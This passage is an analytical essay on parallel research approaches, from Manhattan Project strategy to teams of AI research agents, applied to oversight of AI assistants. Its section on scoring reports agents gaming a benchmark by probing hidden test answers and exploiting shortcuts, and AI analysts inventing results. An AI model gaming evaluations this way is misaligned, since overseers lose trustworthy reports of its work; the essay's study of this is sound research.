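Combining the arrangements can reduce both kinds of mistake. Suppose an idea can go to either of two units, each with two levels that must both approve it. This group of four evaluators passes good ideas with probability 0.74 and bad ones with probability 0.17, which is better than a single evaluator on both counts. Replacing each evaluator with another such group changes the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.06. Sah and Stiglitz show that with enough layers the mistakes disappear, and that only the cost of evaluators prevents this. Sah (1991) points out that such results require an infinite number of parts, and therefore an infinite cost.

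Dai could find this somewhat reassuring. HCH has unlimited copies by definition, so cost would not limit it as it limits human organisations, although it would limit any tree that someone actually built. But the calculation also assumes that evaluators make their mistakes independently. If copies that see the same evidence always reach the same verdict, good ideas still pass with probability 0.7 and bad ones with probability 0.3, however many copies must approve.

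In a tree, assistants can also explain their verdicts, whereas the evaluators in the model only report whether they think a project is good or bad. A good explanation may help the next level recognise a good idea, but it may also help a bad idea get accepted, as in Wentworth's example.

Evaluators may also adjust their standards to the arrangement they work in. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) argue that sponsors become stricter when they know that nobody will recheck their approvals and that some of the projects they receive have already been rejected elsewhere. If standards are fixed, the polyarchy does relatively worse as the share of good projects falls. But in an example where evaluators could adjust their standards and a good project gained as much as a bad one lost, the polyarchy did better whenever fewer than half the projects were good. So an overseer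 who lets any one assistant start an approach should probably tell the assistants that nobody else will check the decision.

### Letting the assistants get on with it

Sah and Stiglitz think a hierarchy can be equivalent to a polyarchy only if the people at the top firmly commit not to intervene. They call it "at best misleading" to argue that an overseer with authority can always do at least as well as a community without one by choosing to leave everyone alone. Someone with the right to intervene also has an obligation to intervene when it seems necessary, and has to gather information to know when that is.

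Suppose the overseer believes that model-building has a ceiling of 0.01, but has let five of the 20 assistants try it. By the overseer's estimate, moving one of them back to crystallography would raise the chance of success there by 0.005 and lower the chance in model-building by only 0.001, when the actual drop would be 0.024. An overseer trying only to do the best for the project would keep moving assistants back until nobody was building models.

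The overseer could give the model-builders a fixed amount of time and computing power and promise not to take it back early. This would protect them from the overseer's mistake, but the overseer would have to make the promise while believing that the resources would probably be wasted. A scientist with her own post and funds can carry on without such a promise.

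## Rival approaches that were assigned, in wartime projects and among AI research agents

The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, chose to pursue several rival approaches at once. They were in much the same position as Kitcher's planner, except that they knew very little about what each method could achieve.

### Several routes to a bomb

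The project needed a material that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and physicists knew of two. Uranium 235 makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium is easier to separate, but a nuclear reactor has to produce it first, and in early 1942 nobody had yet built a working one.

At that point there were five methods of producing one material or the other. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reports that each was expected to cost about $100 million. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes a letter that James Conant, a member of the project's steering committee, wrote to his colleague Vannevar Bush that May. Conant thought that the five methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could make some six months or a year slower than others.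 If the committee dropped two or three, it might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

General Leslie Groves, who became the project's director later that year, took the same view. If one method was good and another was promising, he wanted to build both. He had also learned not to trust estimates. In October 1942 he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, and they said probably to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

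According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the project received authority that December to build full-scale plants for plutonium and for separating uranium by gaseous diffusion, along with a smaller electromagnetic separation plant. The leaders did drop some methods, including the centrifuge. Scherer notes that they ranked it among the two best in December 1941 but cancelled its production plant in November 1942 because they couldn't make it work. Decades later it became the preferred method of poorer countries.

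Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, also chose more than one design for the bomb itself. The "gun" design fires one piece of material into another, and the "implosion" design surrounds a core with explosives that crush it. A small group worked on implosion as a backup. It had low priority because the gun seemed so simple and practical, according to the US Department of Energy's history of the project. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which Oppenheimer didn't expect to be ready during the war.

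In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, so in a gun bomb the chain reaction would start before the two pieces of plutonium had come together, and the bomb would fizzle. By July the leaders had concluded that a plutonium gun would never work. The uranium plants were also far behind schedule, so, as Lenfle points out, the project lacked both the uranium for a gun bomb and a bomb design that would work with plutonium.

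Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within two weeks and moved most of its resources to implosion, where the small backup group had already made important progress. He told Groves that for the next month they should be able to return to the gun design without losing more than a month's time, in case they had misread the measurements. The implosion design was ready by about the end of February 1945, and the project tested it in July. The United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

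The uranium route recovered partly through thermal diffusion, a method the project had rejected at the start. Philip Abelson had been studying it independently for the Navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich the uranium slightly and then feeding the product into the other plants. Groves gave an engineering firm 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By the spring of 1945 the leaders had decided to pass uranium through thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, in that order.

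These three methods began as rivals and became steps in a single process. Lenfle thinks this very probably saved the uranium route. The methods were easier to combine than most rivals because they all produced the same material at different concentrations, so the engineers could connect the plants without redesigning them.

Lenfle concludes that a project like this needs someone with authority over all of it, who can compare the approaches, move people between them and notice when two can be combined. This is reasonable, though thermal diffusion was available in 1944 only because somebody outside Groves's command had been working on it. The scientists at Los Alamos knew much more about the whole project than factored cognition would allow. The whole scientific staff had a weekly meeting where they learned how their work fitted together, which Groves thought existed mainly to keep up morale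 and a sense of common purpose.

It is hard to say how much rivalry between the teams contributed. Abernathy and Rosenbloom, two management researchers whom Lenfle quotes, list the stimulus of competition among the possible benefits of parallel approaches. But everyone at Los Alamos was also strongly motivated to beat Germany to the bomb. This is also one successful project with nearly unlimited money, so we can't infer from it how often assigned rivals are worth having.

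### How many prototypes to pay for

Groves thought time mattered more than money, but most planners have to weigh one against the other. The economist Richard Nelson studied this trade-off at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) found that the case for parallel approaches was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which design was best and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

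Scherer works through an example from a 1961 paper by Nelson. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft and can choose among several designs. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 0.4 chance of being good. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months, while finishing any other design costs $100 million and takes 50 months. The Air Force can test several prototypes at once and go ahead with a good one if there is one. The table extends the calculation to five prototypes.

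| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs a further $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

The second prototype is worth building even if the Air Force places no value on speed. It costs $10 million and saves $12 million on average by lowering the chance of having to finish a bad design from 0.6 to 0.36. The third saves $7.2 million, so it is worth building only if the Air Force values the extra speed. If each month saved is worth $1 million, three prototypes is the best number.

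Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype, drop it if the design was bad and then try another, up to three. This would cost $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but would take 65.7 months. With Nelson's figures, the sequential plan is the better choice when a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. So a planner with plenty of time has less need for rivals who work at the same time.

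Nelson's calculation holds regardless of what motivates the engineers, but only if the designs are good or bad independently of each other. If both rest on the same assumption, so that they are always good or bad together, the second prototype raises the expected cost to $100 million and saves no time. This is a particular worry when the teams are copies of the same AI model.

### Nine copies with different starting points

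In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which describes an experiment on teams of this kind. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem and left them to propose ideas, write code and run experiments without further direction. The copies worked as agents, meaning they chose and carried out their own steps over a long period.

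The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which researchers train a capable model using labels from a less capable one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. In the main task, a small model judged which of two chat responses was better, and a larger model had to learn from these partly wrong judgements. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

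PGR = (student's result − teacher's result) / (student's result with correct labels − teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student would reach 80 per cent if it trained on correct labels. If it reaches 70 per cent with the teacher's labels, it scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and got a best score of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Comparing the people with the agents is unfair because the agents had a combined 800 hours of working time and the people were tuning existing methods. A comparison between two teams of agents is more useful here.

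The researchers gave each of the nine agents in the first team a different, deliberately vague starting direction. One agent might start from tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another from giving some training examples more weight than others. The nine agents in the second team received no directions. In both teams, the agents shared their findings on a forum, could use one another's code, and were not competing for a prize.

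The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, puts the undirected team's final score at almost triple the human baseline, which works out to a little under 0.69. The directed team's final score was 0.97.

Wen and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' ideas were. They had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, combining several models, or self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices at each step. The entropy is zero when all nine agents work in the same family, about 1.9 bits when five share one family and the other four each work in a different one, and about 3.2 bits when all nine work in different families.

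In the undirected team, entropy fell quickly as the agents gathered in a few families, especially self-training. The directed team stayed spread out. The undirected agents may have gathered because they were identical copies, or because the forum showed all of them which ideas were scoring well. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. It also compared only one team of each kind, so some of the difference in final scores may be luck.

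The assigned directions seem to have helped more by improving the best method than by guarding against total failure. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, which use quite different ideas and all scored between 0.62 and 0.93. The researchers had expected failure from many of the directions that succeeded. If they had assigned only the directions they believed in, they would have lost some of these methods.

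Agents did worse with more detailed instructions. In trial runs, they made much less progress when given specific research ideas from a large pool that Claude had written in advance. The pool was again heavily skewed towards self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only reduced the skew. Many of the ideas also sounded sensible but didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted time. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow than without one. Wen and colleagues haven't confirmed these patterns at full scale, but the patterns suggest that an overseer does better to assign an approach and leave the details to the assistant. In amplification, the overseer usually specifies the details too.

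### What the scores were worth

The agents had no reason to outdo one another, but they were trying to raise a score, and they found ways to do it without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of this, and when they blocked one of these methods, the agents found others.

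Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, so the 0.97 is not simply the result of cheating. The researchers also considered the main task the hardest to game. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts, which let them tune their methods to the test questions. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

The agents' best method carried over to other tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second method the researchers tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the coding results. Neither result is much evidence of how the methods would work on a larger model.

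The researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78 on the original task. So the test doesn't show that the 0.97 method would fail on a production model, though nobody has shown that it would work. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the larger model's judgements was too simple. They also say that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. Giving the nine agents different directions doesn't prevent this, because they all worked with the same two models and the same test.

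A follow-up in August 2026 had better results on larger models. Anthropic asked Claude to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude worked on one at a time, searching the literature, proposing methods and testing them. It closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, and its methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had used. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

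These agents mostly converged on methods that the literature already favoured and then improved them. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposals used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Agents can evidently do well without much variety when someone has already published a good method. But if a quite different method would have closed more of the gap, they were unlikely to find it, because nearly all of them were improving the published one.

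### Advice that ignores the rest of the problem

Human scientists may also lose variety if they all consult the same AI system. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated this with an NK landscape, a model of problems whose parts affect one another. A research strategy consists of N yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain animal to test a drug or a certain program to screen molecules. The value of each decision depends on K of the others, and the quality of the whole strategy is the average:

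f(d) = (1/N) Σ φ_i(d_i, the K decisions that affect i)

If K is zero, a scientist can settle each decision separately. If K is large, changing one decision alters the value of many others, so a scientist may reach a strategy that no single change would improve, even though a very different strategy would be much better.

In the main simulations, 100 scientists each start with a random strategy of 20 decisions. In each round, a scientist has a one in ten chance of looking at her contacts' strategies and copying the best. Otherwise she either asks the AI system for advice or tries changing one decision herself. She can explore only some decisions herself, usually 10, and she keeps a change only if it improves her strategy. The AI system advises on only 10 of the decisions, the "computational" ones.

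Fazelpour and colleagues varied how separable these two halves of the problem were. Their measure, modularity, is the share of dependencies that stay within the same half, counting each decision as depending on itself. At a modularity of 1, the halves are independent, and at 0.6, the lowest value they tried, the halves affect each other a lot. They compared three kinds of advice with no AI system.

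| Advice | What the scientist receives | Result when the halves are independent | Result when they affect each other a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The computational half of the best strategy in the community | Better at low and moderate use | No better, and worse at high use |
| Randomised | The computational half of a strategy picked from the top tenth | Better, even at high use | No better, and worse at high use |
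| Personalised | The one computational change that would most improve her own strategy | Better, but by slightly less than randomised advice | Clearly better |

Uniform advice reduced variety by 25 per cent on average, whether or not it improved the results. Some of this loss was useful, because scientists were abandoning worse strategies for better ones. But the community could also settle too early on the best strategy found so far. When the advice didn't suit a scientist's other decisions, she rejected it and lost a round she could have spent exploring. The most versatile scientists, who could explore 15 decisions themselves, often did better with AI advice at first but ended up worse than they would have without it.

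Randomising the advice spreads scientists over several good computational halves, but each half still comes from someone whose other decisions may differ from the recipient's. Personalised advice avoids this problem. To check that this explained its better results, Fazelpour and colleagues tried a system that still copied a whole computational half from one scientist to another but chose the half that best suited the person asking. This system also did much better than uniform advice.

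The personalised systems are very idealised, because they have exact information about what each change would achieve. When Fazelpour and colleagues made the main version recommend a random change some of the time, it did slightly worse, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The scientists in the model can also tell at once whether a suggestion is an improvement, so bad advice wastes only one round, while a real scientist might follow it for years.

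An assistant in an amplification tree is in a similar position to the uniform adviser if it answers a subquestion without knowing about the rest of the problem. That may be fine when the parts are nearly independent, but it works badly in cases like the hardware project, where the best way to fix the laser was to change the algorithm. Asking several assistants for different answers to the same subquestion would resemble randomised advice, which didn't help when the parts affected each other a lot. Giving assistants more context would address this more directly, but they would lose the independence that makes factored cognition easy to manage.

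Each scientist's reward in the simulation depends only on the quality of her own strategy, so nobody competes for credit. Their approaches vary because they start at random points and differ in expertise. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that private incentives could worsen the loss of variety if consulting the AI system brings each scientist quick results while the community needs more of them to explore.

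### Who writes the list

The implosion group and the directed agents worked on approaches that others might have neglected because they were told to, without needing a prize. Instructions kept a backup going until the gun design failed, and stopped nine copies of one model from converging on self-training. Assignment can therefore replace competition, at least for hedging, but whoever gives the instructions also needs a list of approaches to assign.

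Groves started with a good list of methods. By 1941, before he took charge, scientists had identified seven ways of separating uranium 235, and Abelson was still working on one that the project had rejected. In Anthropic's April experiment, people gave the agents their vague directions. When Claude wrote the list of ideas instead, it had much the same bias as the agents that were given no directions.

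An overseer could instead take a list of approaches from published research, as the agents did in August. The people who produced that research had different training and employers, some were competing for credit, and no single planner assigned all their work. So an overseer who assigns approaches successfully may still be relying on variety that came from outside researchers. If AI assistants did nearly all the research in a field, there would be fewer outsiders to borrow ideas from.

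## Which errors rival programmes find and subquestions miss

An overseer with a good list of approaches can hedge between them about as well as competing scientists do. But hedging only helps if people can tell when an approach has failed. A false theory may keep producing answers that look fine, and then somebody has to find out what is wrong with it.

### Giving both theories a fair chance

Kitcher's condition for dividing a community between two rival theories depends on the probability of settling the dispute. The dispute is settled only if researchers solve one theory's problems and, after a fair attempt, fail to solve the other's.

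If everyone works on the favoured theory, the community gains u₁ with probability q₁ (the theory is true) and loses u₁ with probability q₂ (its rival is). On average it gets

q₁u₁ − q₂u₁ = (q₁ − q₂)u₁

If the community divides, the true theory overcomes its problems with probability p, whichever theory that is. The chance of settling the dispute is therefore q₁p + q₂p, which is just p because q₁ and q₂ add up to 1. Settling it is worth u₂, which is less than u₁, and failing to settle it is worth nothing. So dividing is better when

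p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

Suppose p = 0.5, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0.6, so that dividing is worth 0.3. The community should then divide if the favourite has less than a 0.65 chance of being true, and everyone should work on the favourite if its chance is higher. Backing the favourite alone is worth 0.1 when its chance is 0.55, for example, and 0.4 when its chance is 0.7.

Credit may keep the weaker theory going for longer than this. Kitcher supposes that scientists want posterity to remember them as early champions of the theory that wins. A community of 20 that starts out divided then settles with about 20q₁ people on the favourite, which means 11 and 9 when q₁ is 0.55. When q₁ is 0.7, it settles at 14 and 6, although the inequality recommends 20 and 0. (This requires that 6 people are enough to give a theory a fair chance, and Kitcher meant the model for theories that are about equally probable.)

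Another assumption of the model is that a false theory never overcomes all its problems. Suppose instead that its supporters are ingenious enough to manage this with probability f, and that settling on the wrong theory is a loss of 1 to the community. With the other numbers unchanged, dividing is worth 0.3 − 0.8f. At q₁ = 0.55, this beats backing the favourite only if f is below 0.25, so pursuing both theories is the better choice only if somebody usually catches the false one.

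### A second plan or better checking

An overseer who has broken up a question must decide where to spend extra effort. Suppose the plan for finding the molecule's structure has a 0.6 chance of being right and consists of ten steps, each 0.99 reliable. The answer is right only if the plan and all ten steps are right, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.543. If assistants recheck every step and raise its reliability to 0.999, the probability rises to 0.594, but even perfect checking of the steps could not raise it above 0.6.

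The same effort might instead go into a second plan, also with ten steps that are each 0.99 reliable. Suppose this plan has a 0.3 chance of being right and, as in Kitcher's example, the two plans cannot both be right. The chance that one of the two answers is correct is then 0.814, but the overseer still has to recognise which one.

| What the overseer does | Chance of ending with the right answer |
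|---|---|
| Follows one plan without rechecking | 0.543 |
| Follows one plan and rechecks every step | 0.594 |
| Follows two plans and always recognises a right answer | 0.814 |
| Follows two plans and recognises a right answer 73% of the time | 0.594 |
| Follows two plans and tosses a coin | 0.407 |

The second plan is therefore the better choice if the judge picks the right answer more than about 73 per cent of the time when there is one to pick. A judge who always chose the favoured plan's answer, without reading either, would be right in two-thirds of those cases, so comparing the answers has to improve on that by only a few percentage points. Debate between AI systems is meant to help the judge make that improvement.

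The second plan is worth less if both plans could be right. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one is right is 0.667. The judge then has to choose correctly about 86 per cent of the time when only one is right.

The calculation also slightly understates the benefit of checking, because it assumes that the steps of a wrong plan pass their checks as easily as those of a right one. One failed step can expose a wrong plan, as Kirwan's failure over fixed air did. Suppose careful checking exposes half of all wrong plans, and the overseer then switches to the second plan and checks it just as carefully. The chance of success rises to 0.743, although the overseer sometimes has to spend resources on both plans.

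So catching a bad plan depends largely on whether its individual steps show signs of the problem. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, the only sign was often missing evidence, which the judges overlooked.

### What a rival adds besides another answer

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that some evidence against a theory stays hidden until people work on an alternative. His best-known example is Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. According to classical thermodynamics, nothing can keep turning heat from a liquid at a uniform temperature into work. A jittering particle seems to do this, because it uses heat from the liquid to push the liquid aside.

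A direct test would have had to measure the heat a single particle absorbs. Feyerabend argued that no instrument could do this, since the instrument would be subject to the same random fluctuations. Physicists instead used a rival theory, the kinetic theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules. Albert Einstein used it in 1905 to calculate how far the particles should wander, and Jean Perrin's measurements matched his calculations.

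Critics have questioned whether the evidence was so well hidden. The philosopher Ronald Laymon argued in 1977 that the example does not prove Feyerabend's point. The physicist Louis-Georges Gouy had noticed the apparent conflict with thermodynamics by 1888, long before Einstein's calculation. But Gouy also thought that moving molecules caused the jitter, so he is not a good example of someone who saw the problem without the alternative. Physicists do at least seem to have learned what to measure from the kinetic theory.

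In *No alternative to proliferation*, Oriti (2017) makes the general argument as a physicist working on quantum gravity, where experimental tests are scarce. A discrepancy that the established theory treats as negligible may be a central fact in the alternative. Oriti adds that a brief objection is not enough, because scientists have to develop the alternative until it could replace the established theory. This is a lot to ask of an assistant with one subquestion. An overseer who took thermodynamics for granted might ask how thick the liquid is and how fast the particle moves, and get correct answers to both without anyone noticing that the answers mattered.

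Rivals also have a motive to look for faults. The philosopher David Hull, who followed biologists' quarrels over how to classify species, argued in *Science as a Process* (1988) that scientists rarely refute their own favourite ideas, but that this doesn't matter much because other scientists are happy to do it for them. Under the priority rule, scientists get little credit for repeating an experiment, but they can get plenty for refuting a competitor's theory if their own gains as a result.

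The same motive can lead rivals to attack too soon. *How should novelty be valued in science?* describes scientists using odd results to discredit competitors' new hypotheses because novelty brings those competitors such large advantages. Most new hypotheses conflict with a few results at first, and their proponents need time to address them.

Strong motives don't help much when everyone shares the mistake. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argued that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. In one of her examples, anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting had driven human evolution took the chipped stones left by early humans for hunting tools. Others, who assumed that women's gathering had been more important, thought the stones were used to collect and prepare plants. Both groups had described the stones correctly,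 so rechecking the descriptions would not have helped.

Longino thinks that people who don't share an assumption are the ones most likely to notice it. For their criticism to work, a community needs places to publish it, shared standards for judging it, a willingness to change in response, and enough equality that the critics' status doesn't decide the outcome. Having several rivals is not enough if they share an assumption, as when photosynthesis chemists built one model after another on formaldehyde. Copies of one overseer would share even more assumptions than those chemists did.

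Finally, rivals can persist, as Alexander du Toit did with continental drift. He spent years comparing the rocks of South America and southern Africa, and published *Our Wandering Continents* in 1937. Much of the evidence that changed geologists' minds came decades later from the magnetism of rocks and the sea floor, and had little to do with him. But he had developed the theory enough for others to return to it. An assistant stops working on a question once it has answered, unless the overseer asks again.

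Only Hull's argument depends on someone gaining from another person's mistake. An overseer could tell an assistant to develop an alternative from different assumptions, and keep it running for a long time, without offering any reward.

### Many teams with the same data

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues tested something close to this arrangement with people. They gave 73 teams of social scientists survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

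The teams' 1,253 statistical models produced very different estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, 17 per cent were significantly positive, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in the other 12 that the data could not test it. Anyone who had hired only one team would not have known how much the answer depended on which team they chose.

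The organisers also checked every team's code and found some mistakes, and the teams concerned corrected their results. But no team chose to change its models after seeing how far its results differed from the others', so the disagreement revealed a problem without correcting it. Perhaps the teams had little reason to find out who was wrong, since they would all be co-authors anyway.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because they could choose between different measures of immigration and six areas of policy. If so, some of the teams were not really rivals. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) respond that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers start with a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

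Breznau and colleagues reported that the researchers' expertise and beliefs explained very little of the variation, but Breznau later changed his mind about beliefs. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, classified teams by whether participants had said, before doing any analysis, that immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9 per cent were significantly negative, compared with 2.8 per cent of the pro-immigration teams' estimates. Five modelling decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the two groups' estimates. Other participants, who reviewed the models without knowing whose they were, gave both groups lower marks than they gave moderate teams.

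*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* disputes the finding, arguing that the analysis is faulty. The groups' average estimates also differ only slightly until Borjas and Breznau adjust for factors such as the teams' academic disciplines. If the finding holds, it fits Longino's argument, because a team whose members all had the same politics would have had trouble noticing that those politics were guiding its choices.

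Other experiments have found more agreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports reanalyses of the data behind one claim from each of 100 published studies, with at least five analysts per claim. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, but 74 per cent reached the same conclusion and 2 per cent reached the opposite one.

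Analysts can also agree and be wrong. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports 38 separate analyses of brain activity that the organisers recorded by shining light through the skull. At least 80 per cent of the groups analysing one dataset agreed on five of seven hypotheses. Most groups rejected some hypotheses that the organisers expected to be true but that had less support from earlier research.

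### Many copies with the same data

AI systems make such experiments cheap. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used four language models to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets. Another AI system audited every run and rejected a third of them, for faults such as invented results or answering the wrong question. The remaining analyses were proper but still disagreed widely, and on a question about television news and political opinions they disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

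Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. They described the hypothesis as implausible in some runs and told the AI analysts to search hard for support in others. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, even among runs that passed the audit. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference. So an overseer can easily get AI analysts to disagree by telling them what to find, but will learn little about the evidence from this kind of disagreement.

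In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents built on two sizes of Claude studied the same stock-market data. For several questions, one choice explained most of the disagreement. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found it grew by 6.1 per cent a year, while agents that counted shares found it fell by 4.6 per cent. An overseer who saw both figures could easily work out why they differed. But the agents never made some of the choices that human researchers had proposed. Running the same models repeatedly reveals only the disagreements those models are prone to, which an overseer could mistake for the full range of reasonable opinion.

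### Independent teams and replication

In most of these experiments nobody knows the true answer, so they show how much analysts disagree but not who is right. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, collected 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a human gene. They could check these against results for the same drugs and genes from a large set of experiments performed by robots. They counted a claim as replicated if the robots' results went in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance. Among effects that held up across the robots' different experimental conditions, claims from a single paper replicated about 60 per cent of the time.

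For 2,493 claims supported by several papers, Danchev and colleagues measured how much the papers overlapped. The odds of replication were about six times as high for claims whose papers shared the fewest authors as for those whose papers shared the most. Sharing fewer methods made a similar difference. The odds were 0.36 times as high for claims from the most centralised communities, where a few people had written most of the papers. If all its support came from a centralised community, even a claim with many papers was only about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

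Papers that shared an author agreed with each other 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for papers by separate teams. Agreement among people who work together was therefore weak evidence that they were right. An amplification tree would be an extreme case of a centralised community, because the same model writes nearly all of the answers.

Danchev and colleagues only observed these communities, so the overlap may not have caused the difference. Perhaps strong effects are easy to find and attract more independent teams. Centralised communities also tended to use the same methods and read the same earlier papers, which makes it hard to say which kind of overlap matters most. The study did not measure whether the independent teams were competing, so they may not have been rivals.

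Repeating a test exactly can also give a community reproducible results without bringing it any closer to the truth. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018) simulated scientists who compared a new model with the one their community accepted and kept whichever fitted fresh data better. Some only repeated the previous comparison. If both models were false, the same false model could win every time. Mavericks, who picked new models at random and ignored the accepted one, helped the community find the true model sooner. Across several goals, including finding the truth and staying with it, mixed communities did best. The truth was always one of 14 models that the scientists could propose, an advantage that real scientists don't have.

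### Copying whatever looks successful

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) uses 2,301 simulations to study what happens when researchers move to the most successful approach once several have produced some results. Each simulated scientist runs experiments on an artificial world and fits a small neural network to the data as a theory. Scientists with poor theories then copy parts of other scientists' theories. They can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have, while Louis and Dubova can compare it with the whole artificial world.

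On average, theories looked better to the scientists than they really were, even when nobody copied anyone. The gap was larger in more complicated worlds, and larger still when scientists strongly preferred to copy theories that looked successful. This preference made the worst quarter of theories better and the best quarter worse, but hardly changed the average. Copying had made the theories more alike, so the scientists had fewer chances to discover a much better one.

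Louis and Dubova found that communities that copied successful theories, and were good at telling which theories were successful, still did worse than communities with no preference for success. The best theories had a typical error of 87.5 in the first group and 67.7 in the second. The scientists in the first group had correctly identified the best theories available and then stopped producing better ones. A judge who passes the 73 per cent test can still do harm by choosing too early, because the calculation behind that test assumes both answers are finished.

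Louis and Dubova borrow a distinction between problems where the worst contribution matters most and problems where the best one does. Completing the ten steps of a plan is a problem of the first type, because one bad step ruins the answer, so an overseer who replaces the weakest assistants with copies of better ones will probably do well. Choosing a plan is a problem of the second type, because one good plan is enough. Copying the better assistants could therefore help with subtasks but hurt the search for approaches.

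They also used a computer to search for the social habits that made theories look as successful as possible. Compared with communities whose habits were chosen at random, communities with these habits ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but the 32nd for actual success. Anthropic's undirected research agents may have been in a similar position, if their shared forum drew them together.

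The simulated scientists are simpler than real ones. They copy each other's theories but never criticise them, each holds only one theory at a time, and everyone in a community follows the same habits. Louis and Dubova say that a mixture of habits might give quite different results, and they warn against applying the model directly to particular fields.

### Rivals who stay too long

The persistence that helped du Toit can also keep a bad programme going. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientist had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely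 to become highly cited.

Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who was still alive. Even after the scientist's death, they tended to avoid fields where the remaining scientists were close-knit. Danchev and colleagues found a similar pattern among well-supported claims about drugs and genes. The community that formed around a claim was more centralised when some of the original authors were the first to confirm it than when other people were. Danchev and colleagues suggest that outsiders give such claims little attention.

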